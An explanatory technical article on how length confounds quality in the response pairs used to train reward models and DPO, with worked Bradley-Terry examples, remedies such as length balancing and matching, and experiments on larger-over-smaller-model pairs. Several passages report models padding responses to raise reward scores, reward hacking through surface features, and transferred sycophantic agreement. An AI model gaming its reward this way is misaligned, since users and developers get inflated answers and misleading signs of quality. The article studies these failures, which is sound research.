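# Confounding Between Length and Quality in the Response Pairs Used to Train Reward Models

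## Response pairs, reward models and the length confound

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers of language models rely on these scores when no program can check an answer, as with advice, explanations and summaries. They fit the reward model to comparisons between responses, then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists length bias among its unexpected difficulties.

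*BiasReducer* (2026), a paper on correcting reward models, defines length bias roughly as a preference for longer or shorter responses that is unrelated to their quality. A reward model can learn this bias from raters who favor long answers. It can also learn it even if every label is correct, when the longer responses in the training comparisons happen to be better.

### How a pair of responses becomes a score

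To make a response pair, two generators each respond to the same prompt, such as a question about why bread goes stale. A generator is a language model together with its instructions and sampling settings, so the same model counts as two generators if it is told to be brief in one case and thorough in the other. A rater then picks the better response. The standard record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice.

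Preference labels come from several sources. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at a time, and each ranking yields every pair within it, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three datasets, each labelled in a different way. Human annotators compared answers in one, and reader upvotes on a technical forum decided the winner in another. The third had no rater, because its makers prompted a model for a good response and a bad one and labelled them accordingly. Many newer collections use a second language model as the judge.

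An accurate rater, as the term is used here, is a person, model or rule that picks the better response and gives length no weight of its own. Real raters fall short of this ideal (OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time), but it lets us ask what can still go wrong when the labels are correct.

To turn pairs into scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that A beats B is

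P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

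−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, the pair adds about 0.13 to this loss; if it scores two points lower, the pair adds about 2.13. Confident mistakes therefore raise the loss far more than confident successes lower it. The network is usually a language model with one small extra layer that computes the score from the model's internal state at the end of the response.

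The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to both changes nothing, and the same is true of any amount that depends only on the prompt. The pairs therefore carry information only about properties in which the two responses differ. If chosen responses tend to have more of some property than rejected ones, then, other things being equal, a score that rises with that property will fit the labels better than one that ignores it. This is true whether the property is accuracy or word count, because the loss has no term for the rater's reason.

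Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model generates n responses to a prompt, and developers keep the one the reward model scores highest. This doesn't change the language model. In reinforcement learning, the language model, called the policy, generates responses, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual objective as the expected score minus a penalty that grows as the policy's distribution of responses moves away from the starting model's. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, multiplied by a coefficient β.

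Rafailov and colleagues also showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), keeps the pairs and the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the score of a response with

β log [ π(response) / π_ref(response) ],

where π is the probability that the policy assigns to the response and π_ref the probability under the starting model. Minimising the same loss now raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones directly. Whatever regularity separates chosen from rejected responses is still there to be learned. Singhal and colleagues found that DPO lengthened outputs on all three of their datasets, in one of them from 100 tokens on average to 164 (a token is a word or a piece of one).

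### Where a preference for length comes from

A confound is a link between two things that comes from another factor affecting both. In a primary school, for example, pupils with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older and have had more years of lessons. Foot size itself does not affect reading, and the link almost disappears among pupils of the same age.

In a set of response pairs, the generator can be a confounder, as age is in the school example. Suppose a strong model answers in about 300 words, gets the facts right and gives an example, while a weak one writes 120 words and makes a mistake. An accurate rater picks the first response for its content. Over thousands of such pairs, the chosen response is nearly always the longer one, even though no rater preferred length. This is a length confound, an association between length and quality that comes from how the responses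 were sampled, not from how raters judged them.

Two other causes can produce the same symptom, and one is rater error. People may mistake a long answer for a careful one, and language models that act as judges have the same weakness. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) lists length and formatting among the superficial factors that often sway these judges. Some of the labels are then wrong, and better instructions or better judges would correct them.

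The other source of length bias is how the reward model learns. Even if the labels favour length only slightly, training may turn that tendency into a strong rule, because length is easier to learn than whether an argument holds. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models gave close to even odds on most training pairs, and that the few confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a small length skew in the data.

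These causes can operate together, and authors do not always distinguish them. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) draw length as a confounding factor in a causal diagram. They allow both for a common cause of length and content and for annotators who favour long answers, and they propose one method to counter the resulting bias. The difference matters for repairing the data, because better raters do not remove a length confound and can even strengthen it. If the longer response really is better in most pairs, random labelling errors weaken the link between length and the label, and removing those errors strengthens it.

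The discussion below covers this case, in which longer responses in the sample really are better. Researchers have studied it less than one might expect. Curci and colleagues mention the possibility that "stronger models happen to write longer answers on average", note that a larger pool of generators would not obviously remove the resulting association, and leave its full description to future work.

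Length can still be related to quality, since adding an example or a missing step in a proof makes a response longer. A person who asks for a detailed itinerary has reason to prefer the longer of two honest attempts. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of persistent biases in reward models, therefore holds that length should make no difference to the score only when the correctness of the answer stays the same. Grade-school mathematics suits this test well because a correct solution can be lengthened or cut to a few words and remain correct. The standard extends to other kinds of content, where a reward model may give points for an added example but should not give any for the extra length itself.

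### Why correct labels do not prevent the harm

If longer responses are better, a rule that favours them will usually be right on fresh pairs from the same generators. The rule becomes a problem when something other than the original sampling process determines how long a response is.

Suppose a fitted reward model adds half a point for every hundred words, on top of its score for content. If two answers contain the same facts and reasoning, but one uses 200 extra words to restate them, the padded answer scores one point higher, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 73% chance of being the better one. An accurate rater would call the two equal or prefer the shorter. The training pairs contained few such cases, because the extra words in them came from a stronger model and added substance.

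Reinforcement learning produces many such cases. A policy can raise its score by improving its answers or, more easily, by adding words, and training reinforces whatever raises the score. As the policy adds words without adding quality, it breaks the association that made length a useful sign of quality. The penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this down, but the policy can still raise its score by padding within the distance the penalty allows. Singhal and colleagues attribute most of the reward gained on two of their datasets to longer outputs.

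A learned preference for length can also mislead best-of-n selection, even though this method changes no parameters. All n candidates come from one generator. The reward model may have learned length as a sign of which model wrote the response (a between-model association), but choosing well among the candidates depends on how length and quality are related in repeated samples from a single model (a within-model association). The two associations can differ in size and even in direction. If a model's longest answers tend to be its least coherent, rewarding length will make those answers more likely to be selected.

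*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the general pattern in simulated robots, using labels from a known true reward. In one task, a robot arm had to feed a person with a spoon. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so spoons that were closer to the mouth were usually also further towards the back of the head. The learned reward favoured being further towards the back of the head. It ranked 97.6% of unseen pairs correctly, but a robot trained on it moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head, and succeeded in 60% of its attempts, against 99% for one trained on the true reward. Test accuracy did not expose the problem because the test pairs contained the same coincidence as the training pairs. Held-out response pairs from the same generators as the training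 data would also fail to show that a reward model had learned a length rule.

### Measuring the length rule, and three remedies

One can measure how far length alone predicts the labels without training anything. Length-rule accuracy is the share of pairs in which always picking the longer response picks the chosen one, with pairs of equal length counted as half:

length-rule accuracy = P(chosen is longer) + ½ P(lengths are equal).

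In a set of 100 pairs where the chosen response is longer in 60, shorter in 36 and equally long in 4, the figure is 62%. A value of 50% means that the rule does no better than chance, and Singhal and colleagues report values from 55.7% to 63.1% for their three datasets. Curci and colleagues give the same formula for any feature that a response either has or lacks. They require every spurious feature, meaning one the policy should be indifferent to, to score exactly 50%. Where longer responses really are better, accurate labels cannot meet that requirement for length, so the pairs themselves have to change.

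The measure does not distinguish a length confound from raters who like length, since both push it above 50%. It also counts how often the chosen response is longer but ignores by how much. If the chosen response is 200 words longer in half the pairs and 20 words shorter in the other half, the figure is 50%, yet a large gap in length still indicates which response was chosen. An average over the whole dataset can also hide opposite tendencies, such as longer winners in coding and shorter ones in mathematics. Curci and colleagues point out that this cancellation offers no protection, because a model can recognise the kind of prompt and apply a different rule to each.

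Three remedies change the pairs. Length balancing drops or reweights pairs until the chosen response is longer as often as it is shorter, and by the same amounts. Length matching keeps or builds only pairs whose two responses have nearly equal length, so the reward model has almost no length difference within a pair to learn from. Same-model pairing draws both responses from one generator with the same settings, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already did. This removes the differences between models but leaves any link between length and quality among that model's own samples.

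## How accurate labels can teach a length rule

Suppose a dataset has a length-rule accuracy of 70% and no wrong labels. Whether a reward model trained on it learns to give higher scores to longer responses depends on which other features of the responses it can detect. A small example shows this dependence exactly, using numbers invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

### A case with no labelling errors

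The rater always picks the better response, and the better response is longer in 70% of pairs. The reward model has no direct access to quality. It has a cue, such as signs of careful reasoning, that points to the better response in 75% of pairs and to the worse one in the rest. Once we know which response won, the cue and length are independent, so the cue is right 75% of the time among long winners and among short winners alike. In 1,000 pairs the counts are:

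| | Chosen response is longer | Chosen response is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Cue favours the chosen response | 525 | 225 |
| Cue favours the rejected response | 175 | 75 |

By Bayes' rule, the cue multiplies the odds in favour of a response by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and being longer multiplies them by 0.70/0.30 = 7/3. In the Bradley-Terry formula the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so the two factors become two terms in a sum:

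r(A) − r(B) = ± ln 3 ± ln(7/3) = ± 1.10 ± 0.85.

The first sign is plus if the cue favours A, and the second is plus if A is longer. These weights reproduce the true odds for every combination of cue and length, so no other weights give a lower average loss. The reward model therefore gives the longer response 0.85 extra points, although the rater never gave credit for length.

When the cue favours the shorter response, that response leads by only 1.10 − 0.85 = 0.25 points, so its probability of winning is 0.56. This matches the table, where the cue and length conflict in 400 pairs and the cue is right in 225 of them. A reward model without access to length would assign it a probability of 0.75. If the better response is longer in 55% of pairs instead of 70%, the length weight falls to ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 and the probability rises from 0.56 to 0.71.

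Test accuracy does not reveal any of this. The cue outweighs length whenever they conflict, so with or without the length term, the model picks the same winner in every pair and is right in 75% of them. The length term only lowers the loss, from 0.56 to 0.50, because the model assigns its pick a higher probability when the cue and length agree and a lower one when they conflict.

Even if the cue were right in 99% of pairs, raising its weight to ln 99 = 4.60, the length weight would stay at 0.85. Length would then rarely decide between two responses of different quality, but it would have as much influence as before between two that the cue can't separate.

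### When the length weight is zero

Correlation between length and quality doesn't produce a length weight by itself. However strong it is, the best fit gives length no weight under these conditions:

- The rater's choices depend on quality alone.
- The reward model has full information about quality.
- The model's form is right, meaning that the probability of choosing A over B really is σ(quality of A − quality of B), on a scale the model can represent.
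- Data are unlimited, and training continues until the loss stops falling.

The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Under these conditions, a score equal to quality already gives the true probabilities, and once the quality gap is known, knowing length does not improve the prediction of which response will win. The worked case does not meet the second condition, because its cue is wrong a quarter of the time.

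The Bradley-Terry formula always gives the worse response some chance of being preferred, so a rater who is never wrong fits the third condition only as a limit. With such a rater, the loss keeps falling as the weight on quality grows, and the weight on length becomes negligible relative to the weight on quality, provided that the shorter response wins some comparisons where the two are very close in quality.

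Quality and length must also sometimes vary independently. If every extra example in a response adds exactly 80 words, and nothing else changes the length, no number of pairs can show whether the rater preferred more examples or more words.

### The mean route and the correlation route

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach a different conclusion. The paper analyses DPO for a policy whose scores are weighted sums of features. These features are either causal, meaning they determine quality, or spurious, meaning they don't. Ordinary reward-model training is a special case of this setup. The paper assumes score differences stay small, so the logistic curve is nearly straight and the best weights have an explicit formula.

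With one feature for quality and one for length, their formula reduces to something short. Let g and d be the amounts by which response A exceeds response B in quality and in length, and let E[·] be an average over pairs. Let m_g and m_d be the average leads of the chosen response over the rejected one in quality and in length. Then, in the reward-model case,

length weight = 2 × (E[g²] m_d − E[gd] m_g) / (E[g²] E[d²] − E[gd]²).

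The term with m_d is the mean route, by which length gets weight because winners are longer on average. The term with E[gd] is the correlation route, by which length gets weight because length gaps correlate with real quality gaps. By the theorem, the length weight is "generically" nonzero if either m_d or E[gd] is nonzero. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) restates the two routes and adds that both depend only on the distribution of pairs, so collecting more pairs of the same kind does not remove the weight.

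The correlation route enters the formula for the length weight with a minus sign. If longer responses tend to be better but winners are not longer than losers on average, this route alone makes the length weight negative. The restatement suggests instead that the route adds to the weight, because it describes spurious features as inheriting the predictive signal of the real ones.

The minus sign also settles the apparent conflict with the zero-weight conditions. Take a rater who satisfies them. For small gaps, this rater chooses A with probability ½ + g/4. The length lead of the chosen response is then d with probability ½ + g/4 and −d otherwise, which averages to gd/2. Over all pairs, m_d = ½E[gd], and by the same reasoning m_g = ½E[g²]. Putting these into the formula gives

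E[g²] × ½E[gd] − E[gd] × ½E[g²] = 0.

Both routes are open, and their effects cancel exactly. Moya and colleagues allow for this in their proof but dismiss it as a coincidence with probability zero. That would be right if the averages could take any values independently, but an accurate rater makes them depend on each other, since winners are longer only because they are better.

The theorem is therefore correct as a statement about arbitrary averages, but it doesn't show that accurate labels lead to a length weight. In a post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) go further and write that DPO and RLHF make AI systems care about every feature that correlates with true value in training, even with infinite data and no misspecified preference data. This is false under the four conditions above, but it can be true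 if the rater always picks the better response and the weights have to stay small. The probability that such a rater picks a given response jumps from 0 to 1 where the quality gap crosses zero, and small weights produce a nearly straight curve, which can't match that jump from quality alone. If winners are about 100 words longer whether they are slightly or much better, length helps to fit the jump.

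*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) has a similar theorem about prediction in general. It states that a model fitted in one environment will use spurious features if that environment contains any spurious correlations. The proof assumes that using a spurious feature lowers the training loss, which is false when the other features already contain everything the spurious one could add.

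Two of the simulations by Moya and colleagues illustrate the difference a rater makes. The first had no rater and drew the gaps between chosen and rejected responses from a distribution with an arbitrary mean. The spurious weights rose close to the nonzero values in the formula. In the second, a simulated rater used only the causal features, and the spurious weights overshot their predicted size and then drifted down. They were still too large after 15,000 training steps, which the paper attributes to score differences growing beyond the range where the straight-line approximation holds. The zero-weight conditions also give reason to expect the downward drift.

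### Departures that matter in practice

No actual reward model satisfies all the conditions. Most obviously, none has full information about quality. A model with a few billion parameters can't check every claim in a medical answer, so its internal estimate of quality contains errors, and length helps to correct them. More data doesn't change this. Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on simulated pairs in which ten causal features each equaled quality plus noise, while a shortcut feature tracked quality far more closely. They then tested the network on pairs in which the shortcut's relation to quality was reversed. Accuracy on these pairs stayed at about 25%, well below chance, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, because the best available predictor used the shortcut and extra pairs only helped the network find that predictor.

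Even a reward model with complete information about quality can put weight on length if training stops early. At the first step of training, each feature's weight changes in proportion to how much more of that feature the preferred responses have, on average, than the rejected ones. If quality and length are measured in standard deviations, their gaps have a correlation of 0.55, and the rater is accurate, then after one small step length has 55% as much weight as quality. In a linear approximation, the length weight rises to about a fifth of the final quality weight before falling back to zero. With a correlation of 0.99, the model learns the sum of the two features 199 times as fast as their difference, so each has close to half of the weight for most of training.

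This may explain a result that Moya and colleagues obtained with a language model and correct labels. They wrote descriptions of hotels whose value depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities, and added seven irrelevant attributes, such as lobby size, that had a 0.99 correlation with value. They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with DPO for one pass over 5,000 pairs. The model chose the better hotel in 92% of new pairs with the same correlation, 74% when the correlation was removed, and 64% when it was reversed. The model had learned something about real value, because otherwise the last figure would have been far below 50%, but it had not separated value from the irrelevant attributes. A language model is not a weighted sum of two features, so the factor of 199 applies here only by analogy. *Selective Tie Learning* uses a version of the task that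 includes a fixed random term in each hotel's value, which presumably also hides part of the value from the model.

Length is also easier to learn than the soundness of an argument, so it gains weight early in training. Some of that weight remains if training stops after one pass, as it often does for reward models. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect because it favours the features that reduce the loss most per unit of weight.

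### Correlation between models and within them

How much weight length can pick up through these departures depends on how strongly quality and length are associated in the sampled pairs. When responses come from several generators, this association has two parts:

covariance of quality and length = average covariance within a generator + covariance of the generators' means.

If two responses are drawn independently, the gaps between them in length and quality have twice the variances and twice the covariance of a single response's length and quality, so the split applies to gaps in the same way.

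Suppose a stronger model has a mean quality of 7 points and a mean length of 300 words, and a weaker one has means of 5 points and 200 words. Within each model, quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, length has one of 50 words, and their correlation is 0.1. The within-model covariance is 0.1 × 1 × 50 = 5. If each response comes from either model with equal probability, the models' means lie 1 point and 50 words to either side of the overall means, so the between-model covariance is 1 × 50 = 50. The variances also have two parts, 1 + 1 = 2 for quality and 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000 for length. The correlation across all responses is therefore

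55 / √(2 × 5,000) = 0.55.

In pairs from a single model, the correlation between length and quality is 0.1. If quality and length follow a normal distribution within each model, a rule that picks the longer response matches an always-right rater's labels in about 70% of randomly drawn pairs and 53% of same-model pairs. If every pair instead has one response from each of the two models, the accuracy is different and depends on the fixed gap between the models.

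The length weight depends on this correlation and on how accurately the reward model measures quality. When the rater is accurate and score differences are small, the best fit equals the best linear estimate of the quality gap from the information available to the model. The next table gives the length weight, in quality points per 100 words, when the model's measurement of each response's quality has a random error of the stated size.

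| Standard deviation of the error in observed quality | Random draws from both models | Same-model pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0 |
| 1 point | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 2 points | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Quality not observed at all | 1.10 | 0.20 |

Under the zero-weight conditions, a reward model with perfect information about quality gives length no weight, even though length and quality are correlated. But if its estimate of quality has an error of one point, as large as the ordinary variation in quality within a single model's responses, training on a mix of the two models' responses leads it to score 100 extra words as highly as almost half a point of quality.

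### What each remedy should do

**Length matching.** A pair with equal lengths carries no information about the weight on length, because the length term cancels from the score difference. Training on such pairs alone therefore won't teach or remove a length rule, and the weight stays where the pretrained model or the other training pairs put it. Ties that differ in length do push the weight towards zero, and some of the rebuilt datasets discussed later use this effect. Matching selects pairs by length and not by which response won, so it leaves the relation between the cue and the winner intact.

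Pairs of nearly equal length protect less well against a length rule than pairs of exactly equal length. The information a pair carries about the length weight grows with the square of the length gap, so gaps a tenth as large give a hundredth of the information. But if the average quality gap is proportional to the length gap, the quality difference per extra word is the same in the closely matched pairs as in the full set. A reward model trained on enough of these pairs would still learn the same length weight as it would from the full set.

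After length balancing, winners are not longer than losers on average, so a reward model can't learn a length rule from the mean difference in length. It can still learn one from the correlation between length and quality. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a paper on teaching language models new facts through preference pairs, acknowledges the same limit for its own method, which cancels the mean difference in style.

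In the worked case, balancing removes the length weight, as developers want. Suppose they reweight the pairs so that the longer response wins half the time instead of 70%. This divides the odds that the longer response wins by 7/3 at every value of the cue, so the length weight falls by ln(7/3), from 0.85 to 0. Balancing subtracts the same amount whatever the starting weight. If the reward model had full information about quality and the rater followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the length weight would start at 0 and balancing would lower it to −0.85. Longer responses would then win less often in the balanced data than their quality predicts, and the model would fit this with a penalty on length.

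Balancing has this effect because it selects pairs by their outcome. The size of the gaps matters too. Suppose that after balancing, half the winners are 3 points better and 100 words longer than the losers, while the other half are 1 point better and 100 words shorter. The lengths balance perfectly. If the score counts only quality, with one point of score per point of quality, the winners lead by 3 and 1, and the average loss is 0.18. Subtracting a point per 100 words makes both leads 2 and lowers the loss to 0.13, because widening a narrow lead reduces the logistic loss more than narrowing a wide one increases it. The best length weight is therefore negative, even though every label is correct. Balancing should push the weight below zero whenever large quality gaps go with large length gaps among the remaining pairs and the model can judge quality accurately enough to detect this pattern.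 *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* describes a similar danger with pairs in which the better response deliberately scores lower on a spurious feature. Too many of these pairs teach the model to penalize the feature instead of ignoring it.

Whether balancing helps thus depends on how much of the length weight came from poor information about quality. On the same balanced dataset, a weak reward model may end up with a length weight near zero and a strong one with a negative weight.

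In the two-model example, pairing responses from the same model removes the between-model covariance, which cuts the correlation between length and quality from 0.55 to 0.1. With an error of one point in observed quality, the length weight falls from 0.46 to 0.10 per 100 words. The weight falls proportionally less than the correlation because responses from one model are closer in quality. The average squared quality gap falls from 4 to 2, so the same error is larger relative to the gap, and the reward model relies more on whatever else it can observe, including length.

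The remaining weight may be useful or harmful, depending on why a model's longer samples are better. If they contain more worked steps, the weight still rewards words rather than the steps themselves. If a model's longer samples are worse, training on same-model pairs produces a length penalty. For instance, if the within-model correlation in the example were −0.3 instead of 0.1, that penalty would be 0.31 points per 100 words. Training on random draws from the two models would still produce a bonus of 0.25 points per 100 words, because the between-model part outweighs the rest. The length weight learned from those random draws would then have the wrong sign for best-of-n selection.

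## Pairs from one larger and one smaller model

The most rigid way to pair responses across models is to take every chosen response from one model and every rejected response from another. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed such a method, delta learning, in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. A larger and a smaller model from the same family each answer a prompt, and the larger model's response is always the chosen one. No person or judge model compares the two.

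Because no rater labels these pairs, a rater's preference for long answers can't affect the labels. If chosen responses tend to be longer, the difference in length must come from the two models that generated them. Some labels are wrong, however, because the smaller model sometimes writes the better response.

### Why developers adopted it

Preference tuning usually depends on models stronger than the one being trained. For Tülu 3, a family of openly documented language models, developers collected responses to about 271,000 prompts from models with up to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o then scored the responses, which cost roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues wanted a cheaper method that could also work on tasks where no stronger model or human expert can supply good answers.

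A pilot experiment suggested that weak responses might be enough to improve a model. Llama 3.2 3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, averaged 57.8 on eight benchmarks. Training it to imitate responses from older, weaker models lowered the average to 54.0, but training it with DPO to prefer those same responses over still weaker ones raised it to 59.0. Geng and colleagues concluded that the difference between two responses, which they call the delta, can help a model improve even when both responses are poor.

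The full-scale test used Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, with the 3B model's responses as chosen and the 1.5B model's as rejected. Training started from the same 8B model as Tülu 3's own preference tuning. The model's average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 when trained on the original Tülu 3 pairs. The 63.4 and 63.0 each come from the best of several training runs, so the 0.4 lead means little, but it is striking that the Qwen pairs matched far more expensive data.

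Developers have since used the method to train Olmo 3, a major family of fully open language models. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes preference tuning on "high-contrast paired data". According to Curci and colleagues, the developers used delta learning alongside judged pairs and found that the two supplied complementary signals.

The size rule is a fair but imperfect substitute for a rater. GPT-4o's labels agreed with the rule on 80.5% of the pairs in Geng and colleagues' best set. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked size-based labels against known answers, which could separate the two responses in only about a fifth of pairs. Among those pairs, the rule picked the right response 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on agentic tasks, in which a model takes several actions to solve a problem, but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks. Training a stronger model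 on one set of 7B-over-3B pairs lowered its score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points.

### A small surface difference can dominate

Geng and colleagues also ran an experiment on bold section headings that bears directly on length. They generated responses with an exact number of headings and trained Llama 3.2 3B to prefer three headings over two. The model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response before training and 81.1 afterwards, and in some outputs nearly every word was a heading. Training on the reverse preference instead lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with three headings in each response left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

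More headings were the goal here, so the experiment counted as a success, but DPO would treat an unintended difference in the same way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with the user can also pass into a model trained on delta-learning pairs with neutral content.

Geng and colleagues' theoretical argument for the method depends on whether these unintended differences line up with the student's own errors. In their simplified problem, each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and a model is more accurate the closer its direction is to the true one. Training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions. Part of that difference points towards the true direction, because the stronger teacher is closer to it, and the rest comes from the teachers' differing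 errors. If those errors are random, they rarely line up with the student's. If the student is 80% accurate, the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, and the space has more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs can improve the student.

The error part is much larger, however. If the teachers' errors are independent and training never stops, the student ends up pointing in the direction of the difference itself, which in this example corresponds to an accuracy of only 57%. The proof therefore requires that training stop in time and that the errors not reinforce the student's own. Length may violate the second condition. If the student already pads its answers and the larger teacher writes more than the smaller one, training pushes the student to pad even more.

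The chosen responses in these experiments were shorter on average than the rejected ones, at 709 tokens against 777 for the Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B pair, but the typical chosen response could still have been longer. Geng and colleagues suspect that the small models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the maximum length, and a few such failures can raise an average a great deal. In the pairs they read, the 3B model sometimes gave more detail, or wrote out its reasoning where the 1.5B model gave only an answer.

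### How a fixed pair gives the label away

Curci and colleagues worked out how strongly two fixed generators tie a surface feature to the label. Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Let p_c be the share of the larger model's responses that have it, and p_r the share of the smaller model's. If we guess that the response with the list is the chosen one, and count ties as half as in length-rule accuracy, the guess is right with probability

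P(only chosen has it) + ½ P(both or neither have it).

The three possible outcomes add up to 1, so we can replace the second probability and get

½ + ½ [P(only chosen has it) − P(only rejected has it)].

Adding the probability that both responses have the list to each term in the brackets leaves their difference unchanged and turns them into p_c and p_r. Therefore

accuracy = ½ + ½ (p_c − p_r).

If the smaller model uses lists more often, we reverse the guess, so only the size of the gap matters. This is Proposition 1, which Curci and colleagues prove for responses that are independent of each other. The steps above do not need that assumption.

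Suppose the larger model uses a list in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 40%. The formula gives ½ + ½ × 0.30 = 65%. If the responses are independent, only the chosen one has a list in 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of pairs, and the guess is right in all of these. Both or neither have a list in another 46%, and the guess is right in half of these, or 23% of all pairs. Adding 42% and 23% gives the same 65%.

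Length is a number rather than a yes-or-no feature, so it can predict the chosen response better than the formula suggests. In the earlier example of two models that average 300 and 200 words, about 84% of the stronger model's responses exceed 250 words, against 16% of the weaker model's. Checking only whether each response exceeds 250 words therefore identifies the chosen response 84% of the time, while always picking the longer response identifies it 92% of the time.

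Labelling by model size also gives length a weight that an accurate rater would not. In the same example, the stronger model leads by 2 points of quality on average, and its response really is better in 92% of pairs. But if the label always goes to the stronger model, the reward model learns to tell which model wrote a response, and length helps with that even when quality is fully known. For normally distributed features with the same spread in both models, the best-fitting weights are

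weights = (within-model covariance matrix)⁻¹ × (difference between the models' means).

This works out to 1.82 points of score per point of quality and 3.64 per 100 words. A hundred extra words count as much as two points of quality, even though the reward model measures quality without error. An always-right rater would reverse the size rule's label in the 8% of pairs where the smaller model gave the better response. With correct labels, those pairs could train the reward model to follow quality when it conflicts with authorship.

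More pairs from the same two models do not help, because p_c and p_r are properties of the models. The cancellation between domains described earlier can also hide a large gap. Suppose the larger model uses a feature in 80% of coding answers and 30% of mathematics answers, while the smaller model uses it in 30% and 80%. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, both models use the feature in 55% of responses, so overall it does not predict which response is chosen. Within either domain, however, the feature identifies the chosen response 75% of the time.

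### Testing five fixed pairs

Curci and colleagues tested this with a preference dataset built for OLMo2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Many models had written the original responses, and a judge model had ranked them. The researchers kept the prompts, generated new responses with five fixed pairs of models, and marked the larger model's response as chosen. They then trained several models with DPO on the original and the new data, for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs each.

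The table below gives the length differences and the resulting changes in average benchmark score, in percentage points. OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the developers designed the dataset for, was evaluated on four benchmarks. The last column is the mean change across four other models (Qwen2 1.5B, Gemma2 2B, Qwen1.5 4B and Mistral 7B), each evaluated on seven benchmarks.

| Pairs (chosen / rejected) | Chosen response longer | Median lead of chosen response, characters | Change, OLMo2-1B-SFT | Mean change, four other models |
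|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judged dataset | 55.25% | 64 | +4.80 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B / 0.6B | 81.66% | 510 | +0.46 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B / 0.6B | 81.49% | 524 | +0.67 | +0.1 |
| Gemma2 27B / 9B | 86.96% | 723 | −0.53 | +0.5 |
| OLMo2 7B / 1B | 47.72% | 0 | −0.88 | +0.5 |
| OLMo2 32B / 1B | 43.84% | −8 | −0.44 | +1.0 |

In the Qwen3 and Gemma2 pairs, picking the longer response matches the label more than 80% of the time, compared with about 55% in the judged dataset. For OLMo2-1B-SFT, the five fixed pairs lowered the average score by a mean of 0.14 points, while the judged data raised it by 4.80. The other four models also gained more from the judged data than from the average fixed pair, though the difference for Mistral was only about 0.4 points.

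The length gap does not explain which fixed pairs did badly. OLMo2-1B-SFT got worse on both OLMo2 pairs, where length barely predicts the winner, and improved slightly on both Qwen3 pairs, where length predicts it very well. For the other four models, the pairs ranked differently, and the OLMo2 32B/1B pair did best of the five. Length may still matter within single domains of the OLMo2 pairs, which the table doesn't separate, but a large part of the shortfall must have another cause.

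Curci and colleagues tested whether formatting alone could distinguish chosen from rejected responses. They took answers to grade-school mathematics problems from two of the model pairs, one of them an OLMo2 pair with little difference in length, and recorded 11 features of each answer, such as bold text, numbered lists and boxed results, but not length. A simple classifier then used these features to rank the responses. The probability that it ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one was 83% for the first pair and 100% for the second, where formatting separated the two models' answers completely.

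Some of that formatting may reflect quality, because a smaller model may be more likely to omit a marker that the task requires. When it does, the marker is a sign of the better response. Curci and colleagues argue that both models would produce a required marker, so it could not distinguish them, which would be true if both models always followed instructions.

### What else could explain the shortfall

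Reward accuracy during training is the share of pairs in which the model being trained gives the chosen response the higher implicit score. Averaged over models, pairs and training settings, it was about 27% higher on the fixed pairs than on the judged data, yet training on the fixed pairs improved benchmark scores less. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the model gets better at predicting the labels through features that don't make its answers better.

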